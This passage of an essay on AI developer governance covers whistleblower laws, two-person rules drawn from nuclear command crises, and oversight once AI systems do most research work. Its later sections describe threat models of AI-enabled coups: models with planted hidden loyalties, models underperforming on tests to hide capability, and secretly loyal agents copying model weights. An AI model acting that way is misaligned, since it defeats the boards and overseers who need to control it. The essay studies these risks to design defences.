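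A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports about security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department took too long. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, and couldn't sign these rights away in an employment contract. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. Congress doesn't appear to have passed either version.

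SB 53 and the federal bill both refer to a "specific" and "substantial" danger, which can be hard to show for AI. A tester might think there is a 5% chance that a model will escape its test environment next month but have no idea what it would do afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would protect the tester, but also more people who turn out to be wrong.

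### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | Flow of information | Cost of retaliation | Pull of equity | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo's agency model | Staff report directly to the board | Lower, because managers can't freely dismiss them | Safer salaries, but staff may keep their shares | Little change |
| Internal audit | The board learns how far to trust other reports | Lower for auditors, and perhaps for staff who confide in them | Could be lower for auditors | None over models |
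| Apollo's two bodies | An overseeing board gets test reports and usage data | Little change | Little change for staff | The overseeing board can block internal use |
| Centralised project | Several bodies hear about dangerous abilities | Lower, through anonymous dissent | Depends on whether staff keep shares in their old companies | Staff can pause, and the board must approve each stage |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Outsiders check part of the work and publish reports | Little change for staff | Evaluators aren't OpenAI employees | None over models |
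| SB 53 | Directors get quarterly updates | Lower for covered employees | No change | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | More protected routes to the authorities | Lower, including for contractors | No change | None |

Every proposal would improve the flow of information, and several would make retaliation harder, but hardly any would do much about the control team's own shares in the company. Under the reporting condition used earlier, a tester in a crisis stayed silent even with perfect protection from retaliation, because her share of the company's gain was too large.

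A company could pay its control team in cash, or in a fund that holds shares in many companies, instead of in its own shares. New staff might refuse to join without a much higher salary, since shares make up a big part of pay at AI developers, and staff who already own shares would still have a conflict of interest unless they sold them. A milder option is to stop the control team from selling its shares for several years, so that a danger somebody hid has more time to come out and lower the price before they can sell. This would work less well for a danger that nobody could trace back to the model.

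Few of the proposals also include the power to act. The overseeing board in Apollo's proposal could keep a model out of internal use, and the staff in Hastings-Woodhouse's could stop a training run, but most of the others rely on a board or a regulator to react in time. If a model is already attacking somebody's computers, a short pause that a junior engineer can order is probably more useful than a very good report the next morning.

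### Friction, capture and leaks

Every independent check takes time. Caputo concedes that safety teams could obstruct decisions, and that money spent on safety can't be spent on the benefits of AI. Schuett replies that a delay may also be good for the company, citing Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example supports checking a demonstration, but it doesn't show that investors would reward a six-month delay because of a small chance of catastrophe. A delay could also help a less careful rival.

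The delay is easier to justify if a company uses the slowest checks only for decisions it can't reverse. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would decide lower-risk, reversible matters by a simple majority and all others by a larger one. A company could let managers fix a minor fault in a released chatbot but require the board's approval to publish a model's files.

Capture is harder to prevent, because managers can influence people without firing them. An auditor may want a job in product development next year, and an outside evaluator may want another contract or access to the next model for its research. Moving a power from the chief executive to someone else only helps if that person is independent of the chief executive. A company could let the SSC choose the evaluators and decide whether to renew their contracts. It could also use more than one evaluator, so that a friendly report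 would stand out if another evaluator's report was critical.

Greater access increases the risk of leaks, because more people would see the company's most valuable secrets and some might copy them or describe them to a friend. This is a reason to control what auditors and evaluators can take out of the building. It is a weaker reason to keep them from talking to staff, since an employee who can raise a concern with a trusted auditor has less need to go to a journalist.

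### A team that answers to nobody

The most serious objection is that a protected team could abuse its position. Its leader might believe that all advanced AI is too dangerous and exaggerate every result until the board stopped the company's research. The chief executive couldn't fire this person, and the directors might not understand the tests well enough to notice that the team, rather than management, was now misleading them.

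None of these proposals requires that much protection. The directors could keep the right to dismiss the head of a control team, provided they gave reasons. Auditors could check the team's tests as well as management's claims, and outside evaluators could repeat the most important tests. The team could have the power only to give advice and order short pauses. Even the Fed's governors, with their long terms, pursue goals that Congress set.

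The hard part is deciding what counts as a good reason for dismissal. Hiding or inventing a result clearly should count, but raising a false alarm should not, because even a good tester will raise many. If the directors could fire a tester for false alarms, her successor would wait until he was almost certain before telling them anything.

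## Shared custody and joint authorisation, tested in nuclear crises

A company can give a control team real power without trusting any one member with all of it by requiring two people for the most dangerous acts. Armed forces with nuclear weapons have done this for decades. Nuclear states also put locks on the bombs, even though their armed forces have some of the strictest reporting lines in the world and a soldier who disobeys can go to prison.

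### Why nuclear states added locks

In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found that protection against the theft or misuse of American nuclear weapons in Europe depended on one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, the finding led to coded locks called permissive action links. A weapon with one won't work until somebody enters a code, which its guards don't normally have.

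Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone. It was the main safeguard before the coded locks, but it couldn't work in most American nuclear-armed fighters, which had only one seat. With separate custody, the people who would use a weapon don't hold it, or hold only part of it. In the late 1940s, for example, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept America's bombs, so a rogue general would have needed a second organisation's help.

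All these barriers can also prevent a legitimate launch. Peter Feaver, the political scientist who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) about civilian control of American nuclear weapons, called this the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. If a state keeps its weapons in a few places and all the codes in the capital, misuse is difficult, but one enemy strike on the capital could make the weapons useless. If it scatters the weapons and gives local commanders advance permission to launch, they will probably survive an attack, but a single reckless commander could start a war.

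Sokolski and Tertrais's book follows Feaver in arguing that states tend to prioritise being able to use nuclear weapons when ordered over preventing unauthorised use. Until 1977, the US Strategic Air Command reportedly used missile launch procedures that bypassed the normal codes. Until 1998, Britain kept a type of nuclear bomb that crews armed by turning a bicycle lock key.

### What a second person adds

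Suppose each of two officers would obey an unauthorised order with probability 0.2. If both must agree and they decide independently, the order is carried out with probability 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). But if both are afraid of the same general, whatever makes one give in will probably make the other give in too, and the risk stays near 0.2.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. If p is each officer's chance of obeying and r is the correlation between their choices, the chance that both obey is

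p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, this comes to 0.12, so half the benefit of the second officer has gone.

Requiring a second officer also makes it more likely that a valid order will be blocked. If each officer independently blocks a valid order 10% of the time, perhaps by misreading a code, the pair blocks it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

| Who must agree | Unauthorised order goes through | Valid order wrongly blocked |
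|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 10% |
| Two officers, deciding independently | 4% | 19% |
| Two officers who fear the same superior | Near 20% | Up to 19% |
| Any two of three, deciding independently | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Two officers who fear the same superior will obey together, but their honest mistakes may still be independent. Requiring both to approve an order can therefore block nearly twice as many valid orders as relying on one officer, while preventing hardly any more bad ones. Letting any two of three officers decide does better than a single officer on both counts, although a third person then has access.

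Whether joint consent is worthwhile also depends on how common unauthorised orders are and what they would do if carried out. If 10 in every 1,000 orders are unauthorised, two officers judging independently would stop about 1.6 more of them than one officer would, but would also wrongly block 89 more valid orders. That is well worth it when the orders are to fire a missile, but far from worth it when they are to move a truck.

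### Algeria, April 1961

In April 1961 France was about to test its fourth nuclear device at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. Algeria was then French territory, and President Charles de Gaulle was moving it towards independence. On the night of 21 April, four generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop him. For the next three days, the test site received orders from both sides.

In his own chapter of the book, Tertrais reconstructs the events from memoirs, interviews and information from France's Atomic Energy Commission. General Jean Thiry commanded the unit that ran the test and reported to the defence ministry and the commission. The colonel who ran the base answered to Paris for operations but to the regional Sahara command for defence and public order, and his supplies came from Algiers.

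De Gaulle brought the test forward to 24 April or as soon as possible afterwards. Challe phoned Thiry, a fellow air force general, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels, according to the memoirs of the physicist Yves Rocard. Thiry gave a vague answer. The regional commander then joined the coup, and his headquarters told every unit in the Sahara to obey Challe. Thiry had the authority to choose the time of the test, and he seems to have hesitated for about a day. He may have been waiting to see who would win, like the officers in Singh's account of coups, but the wind forecast for the 24th was also bad.

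The commission's staff urged him to go ahead. Nobody was sure which side the troops at the base were on, so the colonel kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. A heavily guarded but empty convoy set off for the device's tower, about 50 km away, while an engineer drove the nuclear part there in his Citroën 2CV. Thiry's team detonated the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April. Nobody at the base knew that the coup's leaders had given up about four hours earlier.

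The outline of these events is fairly well established, but the motives are less certain. Witnesses disagree about when Paris gave the final order, and the available presidential archives have no details. In a popular version, France set off the device to keep it from the rebels. Tertrais thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge, as three people close to him later said, although fear of capture probably influenced Thiry's choice of day. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins repeated the popular version but in 2008 dismissed it as something that never happened. He evidently took the episode more seriously later, because RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes a book he wrote around it.

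Tertrais doubts that the rebels ever came close to having a usable weapon. The nuclear part and the explosives were in stores 200 to 300 metres apart, the mechanism for assembling them was in the test tower, and starting it took a key that the military held. This separation would have made theft difficult, but Challe didn't need to steal the weapon if Thiry was willing to delay the test, which Thiry could do without anyone else's consent. Thiry hesitated even though his reporting line to Paris was clear on paper.

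### Crimea and Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had a briefcase called the Cheget, a portable terminal for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had one too. Both men supported the hardliners who put Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea on 18 August 1991.

Prosecutors later published testimony from the officers responsible for Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, which Tsypkin (2004) translates in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. Three of the officers were on duty about 100 metres from his house when their lines went dead at 4:32 p.m. They were supposed to take orders only from the president, but the KGB controlled their telephones and decided who could enter the grounds. A general who had joined the coup told the senior officer that the silence was deliberate and that Gorbachev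 knew about it. Their commander in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The officers due to relieve them had no radio or telephone where they were staying, and learned of the coup from a transistor radio that a border guard gave them.

The next day the general staff ordered the whole group to Moscow. They took the terminal, its memory erased, and handed it over at the airport. Tsypkin blames decades of fear of the KGB for how readily the officers and their superiors accepted all this. The episode is a good example of a whole group under one feared superior.

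The plotters still don't seem to have gained control of the missiles. Tsypkin cites well-informed sources who say the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also switched off the other two briefcases. There is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice president who took Gorbachev's place, ever received one.

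The testimony from Crimea is detailed and first-hand. The evidence about the three commanders is weaker, and some of it comes from the memoirs of the air force chief, who had every reason to say afterwards that he had doubted the coup. Accounts conflict about what the briefcases could do. The officer in charge of them testified that the system couldn't work without the president's terminal, but the prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the briefcase was unnecessary and that the generals and the KGB had been in control, according to The Moscow Times. According to the National Security Archive (2021), the US senator Sam Nunn discussed the matter with Gorbachev on 2 September and was not reassured.

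The three people who held terminals were formally separate, but two of them were on the same side, and their allies controlled the third man's telephone lines. If the commanders did block the plotters, the plan failed because it needed people outside the conspiracy. Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and by 2004 a service that answered only to the president controlled his communications.

### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

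The United States requires two people for many steps in handling and launching nuclear weapons, but the president alone decides whether to use them. Other officials advise the president and check that an order is genuine. On two occasions, a senior official worried about the president reportedly added a check of his own.

The first was James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in August 1974, when Richard Nixon was about to resign over Watergate. The New York Times, as described by Time, reported that Schlesinger feared Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly. He later said he had told the military that "any order from the White House" that didn't come through him should go to him and was "not to be acted upon", according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, part of the Pentagon's official history. These words cover all orders, though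 retellings often say he blocked nuclear launches in particular.

Nobody has found an order from Nixon that would have put the instruction to the test, and most of the evidence for the instruction goes back to Schlesinger, who told reporters about it himself. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that no document or other official supports his story. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General George Brown, did send commanders a message on 8 August asking for more vigilance. But a magazine article by Blaine Taylor quotes Brown as saying that troop orders had to go through a Pentagon command centre anyway, in which case the instruction may have changed little. History News Network's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?* suggests that nobody would write down such an order. That is a fair point, but it makes the story very hard to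 disprove. The Pentagon's historians accept that Schlesinger guarded against improper orders. He probably said something of the kind, but how far it went is uncertain.

The second case is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) says he told her that only the president can order a launch, but that he doesn't carry it out by himself. Milley then called a short meeting of officers to go over the procedures, and told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's call.

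The Japan Times (2021) relays a more dramatic account from Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book, in which Milley told the officers to consult him before acting on any order to attack and asked each of them to agree aloud. He reportedly considered their answers an oath. The Arms Control Association's *The Military Role in Nuclear Command and Control* repeats words that the New York Times attributed to him: "You do the process. And I'm part of that procedure."

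In his memo, Milley denies that he tried to change the process or put himself in the chain of command. He says he belongs to the "chain of communication", because the rules already call for a conference in which the defence secretary, the chairman, a lawyer and others verify the order and discuss whether it is legal. In both versions, he held the meeting and stressed the procedure, but they differ on whether he was reminding the officers of a rule or adding one. Trump never ordered a launch, so the officers didn't have to choose between the president and the chairman.

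### Loyalty to the constitution or a breach of the chain

Martinez and Seyler (2021) reported in *Milley defends calls to China amid concerns about Trump* that Milley told the Senate his loyalty was to the nation, its people and the Constitution. Most people who break a chain of command would say something similar, so it matters what each man did.

Schlesinger is easier to defend. Military orders normally went through the defence secretary, so an aide who phoned an army unit directly would have been bypassing the chain of command, and telling the unit to ignore the call would have protected that chain. Schlesinger would have breached it if he had meant to hold back a genuine order from Nixon because he thought Nixon unfit, and his own account doesn't rule this out. Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon, was furious about the press reports and wrote that it was "inexcusable" to suggest that military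 commanders might become involved in something illegal.

Milley had less authority than Schlesinger, because the chairman is an adviser. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, point out that Defense Department guidelines include the chairman in the discussion before a decision to attack. Reminding officers of this was part of Milley's job, but making his own involvement a condition of any launch would have given him a veto he did not have in law. His memo is self-interested, but it is consistent with the published rules, and somebody planning to claim a veto probably wouldn't have told the acting defence secretary about Pelosi's worries.

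An official who was sure that a president's launch order was insane would be right to stall, even though this breaks the chain of command. Removing a president takes days at best, a launch takes minutes, and millions of people could die. But an informal check depends on the judgment and motives of whoever imposes it. A general who can delay an insane order can also delay a sound one, and the next general may have worse reasons for doing so. Because these checks are at least partly secret, nobody can vote on them or correct them. A country that wants a second person to agree to a nuclear launch should write that into law. An AI developer that wants to require a second person's consent need only change its rules.

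### Which acts at a developer could need two keys

The most dangerous powers at an AI developer are control over a model's weights, restrictions and training. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Developers publish little about which employees hold these powers, so the second column below is a guess at the usual arrangement, and the last column is a suggestion.

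| Act | Who can probably do it | Can the company undo it? | Whose consent it could need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights out of secure storage | Engineers who run the storage and computing systems | No | Two people from different departments, one of them outside management |
| Lift restrictions on a dangerous ability | Engineers who run access to the model | Only for future use | The control team, and someone outside management for the worst abilities |
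| Start a very large training run | Research leaders and the engineers who run the computers | Mostly, by stopping it | Someone outside management, before the start |
| Shut down a run or a model | Engineers on duty | Usually | Nobody for the shutdown, two people for the restart |

"Outside management" could mean a member of the board's safety committee, but a director can't be on call for every engineering job. The committee could instead appoint a few keyholders, set their pay and have sole power to dismiss them. The reporting line matters most here because it affects whether the two consents are independent. Two engineers under the same vice president are in much the same position as two officers who fear the same general. If they also own shares in the company, an upcoming share listing would give them both the same financial incentive.

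At OpenAI, a second key would turn the Safety and Security Committee's right to delay a release into a rule that the company can't release a model until a keyholder agrees. A second key wouldn't help much at Meta or xAI if the board appointed the keyholder, because one man at each company can choose the directors. At those companies, the key would have to go to an outsider the founder can't replace, such as a regulator or an evaluator.

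The approval system needs protection too. An administrator who can edit the list of keyholders can bypass them, just as the KGB could make Gorbachev's briefcase useless by cutting the telephone lines. Changes to the system should therefore also require two people, ideally from departments that don't share a boss. Staff may also get round the rule out of convenience. If an engineer gives her password to a fellow keyholder before going on holiday, that person can authorise actions alone until she comes back.

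### Where the comparison fails

Copying a model's weights, unlike stealing a bomb, leaves the original in place, so the company might not notice the theft for months. The stolen copy will usually run for whoever has it, whereas a coded lock built into a bomb stays with the bomb. A popular model may also be running in many data centres at once. Joint consent protects the weights only if it covers every copy, including the backups.

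The other big difference is speed, because a model that is attacking outside computers can do a great deal of damage while people look for a second keyholder. Suppose that on a Saturday night each of two people has a 70% chance of answering the phone within ten minutes. A shutdown that needs both to agree has a 49% chance of happening in time, compared with 91% if either can order it. One person should therefore be able to stop a model, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, although models that hospitals or power companies depend on may need a backup before anyone can safely switch them off.

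Developers have an easier problem than nuclear states in one respect. A nuclear state wants its enemies to believe that its weapons will always fire, so it can't accept a system that blocks 19% of valid orders. A developer rarely needs that certainty about a release. If a cautious keyholder wrongly holds back a model for a week, the company loses money and perhaps some customers. So a developer can strongly favour "never" for releasing a model or copying its weights, and "always" for shutting one down.

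Joint consent also assumes that dangerous acts still need people, which will become less true as AI systems do more of a developer's work. Keyholders need practice as well. Milley wrote in his memo that staff go through the launch procedures every day, although no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. A keyholder who approves 50 routine requests a day will soon stop reading them, and one who gets a single request a year may not remember what to check. A developer could require the second key only for rare decisions and hold regular drills. In one drill, an executive could phone a keyholder late at night with an urgent order to bypass the board, and the safety committee could check whether anyone had reported the call to it by morning.

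## What changes when AI systems do the team's work

A leader who wants to do something improper usually needs other people to do most of the work, and any of them can refuse or tell somebody. Nobody designed this check, and it exists even in organisations without a control team. A chief executive who wanted to use a suspended model without the board's knowledge would need engineers to restore access, others to switch off the alarms, and someone to find the computing power.

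Suppose each person on such a project has a 5% chance of exposing it, and they decide independently. With n people, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.95ⁿ. The last column shows the same project at a company where staff are frightened and only a fifth as likely to expose it.

| People who know about the project | Stays hidden if each has a 5% chance of exposing it | Stays hidden if each has a 1% chance |
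|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |

Replacing 45 of the 50 people with software would therefore hide the project better than frightening all 50. The 5% figure is invented. A leader can also already weaken the check by splitting up the work so that most people see only a harmless part.

The software might refuse too. But 45 copies of one model will tend to decide alike, so they may add only about as much protection as one extra person, which would lower the 77% to 74%. A leader who is refused can also reword the request and try again with a fresh copy. Unlike asking a second engineer, this creates no second witness, only a log entry, which helps only if somebody reads it.

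### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They worry that a few people could use AI to seize a state, and think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do so. Their argument assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and strategy, which today's models are not. But some of the first steps the paper describes would happen inside an AI developer.

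The first danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys the institution's leaders. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out legal orders that a decent engineer would have refused. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that leaders who depend on people have to offer them a justification they can accept, a step that leaders with AI workers could largely skip.

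The second is hidden loyalty, where a model appears to serve the institution but works for one person. Planting one today would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Once AI systems do that work, a chief executive could have them plant the loyalty in the next model, which would pass it on to its successors.

The third is exclusive access. A chief executive might demand unmonitored use of the strongest model, perhaps because monitoring slows him down, while everyone else gets a weaker one. If the model were secretly loyal to him, he could also tell it to do badly on tests to hide how capable it was.

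A reporting line to the board helps most with exclusive access, because an engineer can see who uses a model and how much computing power they use, and can tell the directors. It helps somewhat with open obedience, because directors can insist on approving the rules that AI workers follow, and staff can warn them when management wants to loosen those rules, at least while human staff are still involved. It does very little about hidden loyalty, because a tester who fails to detect it will sincerely but wrongly tell the directors that the model is sound.

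Replacing staff with AI systems could sometimes strengthen a board. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and that threat would have been much weaker if AI systems had done most of the work. The directors could have waited if they controlled the systems. But if Altman's allies had held the administrator accounts, he might have kept the systems running after the board fired him.

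### Who would receive the results

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone get round a developer's security or plant a hidden loyalty. In private organisations, they should also refuse to help executives undermine the board's ability to oversee those executives. This last rule is close to the part of loyalty that requires staff to refuse orders that bypass the board. A model that followed it would presumably refuse to write the directors a misleading summary of a test.

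A model might only appear to follow the rules, so Forethought also wants independent auditors to check it for hidden loyalties. They would have access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally its training code. Several groups of employees and outsiders should have access to the strongest research models, so that no small group of executives has much better models than everyone else. Developers should log how people use these models and check the logs against each person's job. Projects that use a lot of computing power could require approval from more people.

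Someone has to receive the findings these safeguards produce. Forethought's list of people who should get sensitive information about capabilities and use includes employees, government officials, legislators and expert bodies, but not the developer's own board. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought wants boards to be strong and independent and includes directors on a separate list of people who could have access to the strongest models. Copying it would still be a mistake, because if the person who reviews the logs reports only to the chief executive, any evidence of the chief executive's own misuse goes to the chief executive. The auditors' findings and records of how senior managers use the strongest models should go straight to the board's safety committee.

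The directors would need help to read it all. Their own AI assistant could raise the chance that the board finds out for itself, which is p in Aghion and Tirole's model. But an assistant built on the company's AI model might share whatever hidden loyalty the directors were looking for. A rival developer's model would be less likely to share that loyalty, though few companies would want to show it their logs.

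Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that they would still help, because removing some of them would require another organisation's agreement, and because many leaders would misuse AI only if they had an easy opportunity.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from start to finish while a human supervises, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured is fully autonomous.

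These figures come from the company they describe. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reported in November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says human researchers remain in control and mainly use the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can work as a researcher by March 2028.

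METR had much better access than most outsiders, but its readers can't check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a respectable reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from directors or trustees.

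They would have needed more than the published documents that month. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the one for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models. In the safety document for its newest released model, dated the day before, the company said that this model hadn't met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a director who had read only the safety document could have thought there was more time.

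So the premise of "AI-Enabled Coups" doesn't hold yet, because people still supervise the work. But they are supervising more of it each month. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A reviewer with a long queue, like an overloaded board, has a reason to approve things quickly. The Decoder describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, and Anthropic thinks it is already heading that way. At that ratio, one person could do the work of the 50-person project in half their time.

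Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance their next frontier models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The delay would give people time to look for a hidden loyalty in the new model before it could pass that loyalty on. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading developer, in an arrangement based on bank supervision, and they might be able to check what the company counts as safety work.

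### AI systems as members of the control team

AI systems already do much of the control team's routine work at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 50 of these go to humans.

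People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. They couldn't read them all, so the software that chooses the 50 has a good deal of real authority. If it consistently ranked one kind of problem too low, the staff could report honestly to the board for months without mentioning that problem.

An AI tester has some advantages over a human one. It has no shares in the company and no salary or career to lose, so in the reporting condition both k (the tester's share of management's gain) and L (its loss from retaliation) would be zero. A well-trained model might tell the directors things that employees would be too frightened to report. Forethought recommends "AI whistleblowing", in which a model alerts independent parties if somebody asks it to help with a coup.

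Managers can, however, retrain an AI tester. A fired employee still knows what she found and can tell a journalist or a court, but a retrained model may keep no trace of its objection. For a model that tests other models, the important parts of the reporting line are who writes its instructions, who can retrain it and who receives its findings. The board should have to approve changes to the first two, just as it should have to approve the dismissal of a human head of testing.

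At this scale, even a monitor that is rarely wrong would make many false accusations. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If a monitor wrongly accused someone in one of every million decisions, it would make about 1,000 false accusations a month, and directors would soon stop reading them. Many would probably fall on the control team, whose members test models by asking them for weapons instructions. Some researchers also build models with hidden loyalties to learn how to detect them. Forethought admits that it is hard to tell this work from real misuse, and suggests either allowing it and reviewing the logs afterwards or requiring several people to approve it first.

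A model that reports on its users could also make people afraid to report concerns. If a tester used the company's AI system to draft a letter to a director, managers with access to the record might learn of the letter before the director did. Staff at AI developers have reason to worry about this, since OpenAI asked researchers to unlock their phones during a leak inquiry. It would be safer to limit automatic alerts to a few acts, such as copying a model's weights or switching off its monitoring, and to send them to the board's committee, which would check the facts before telling anyone else.

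The alerts are also only as trustworthy as whoever trained the model. A chief executive could train it to report anyone disloyal to him. Giving the job to a committee doesn't fully solve this. Forethought warns that a committee could seize power itself if every AI system obeyed its interpretation of the rules.

AI systems that stop work as a precaution during a fight between the board and the chief executive can help a coup, as Davidson points out in the AXRP interview. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing, the 10% could be enough for the coup to succeed. At a developer, a few obedient agents could copy a model's weights while thousands of others waited for instructions.

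That is a good reason to keep people on the most dangerous projects even when AI systems could do all the work. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence after it becomes possible to replace them, with separate human teams in charge of different stages of development. If each person who understands an improper project has a 5% chance of exposing it, it takes 14 such people to make exposure more likely than not. A company trying to cut costs will find it hard to justify paying 14 people to watch work that one could supervise, so the board would probably have to set the minimum number itself.
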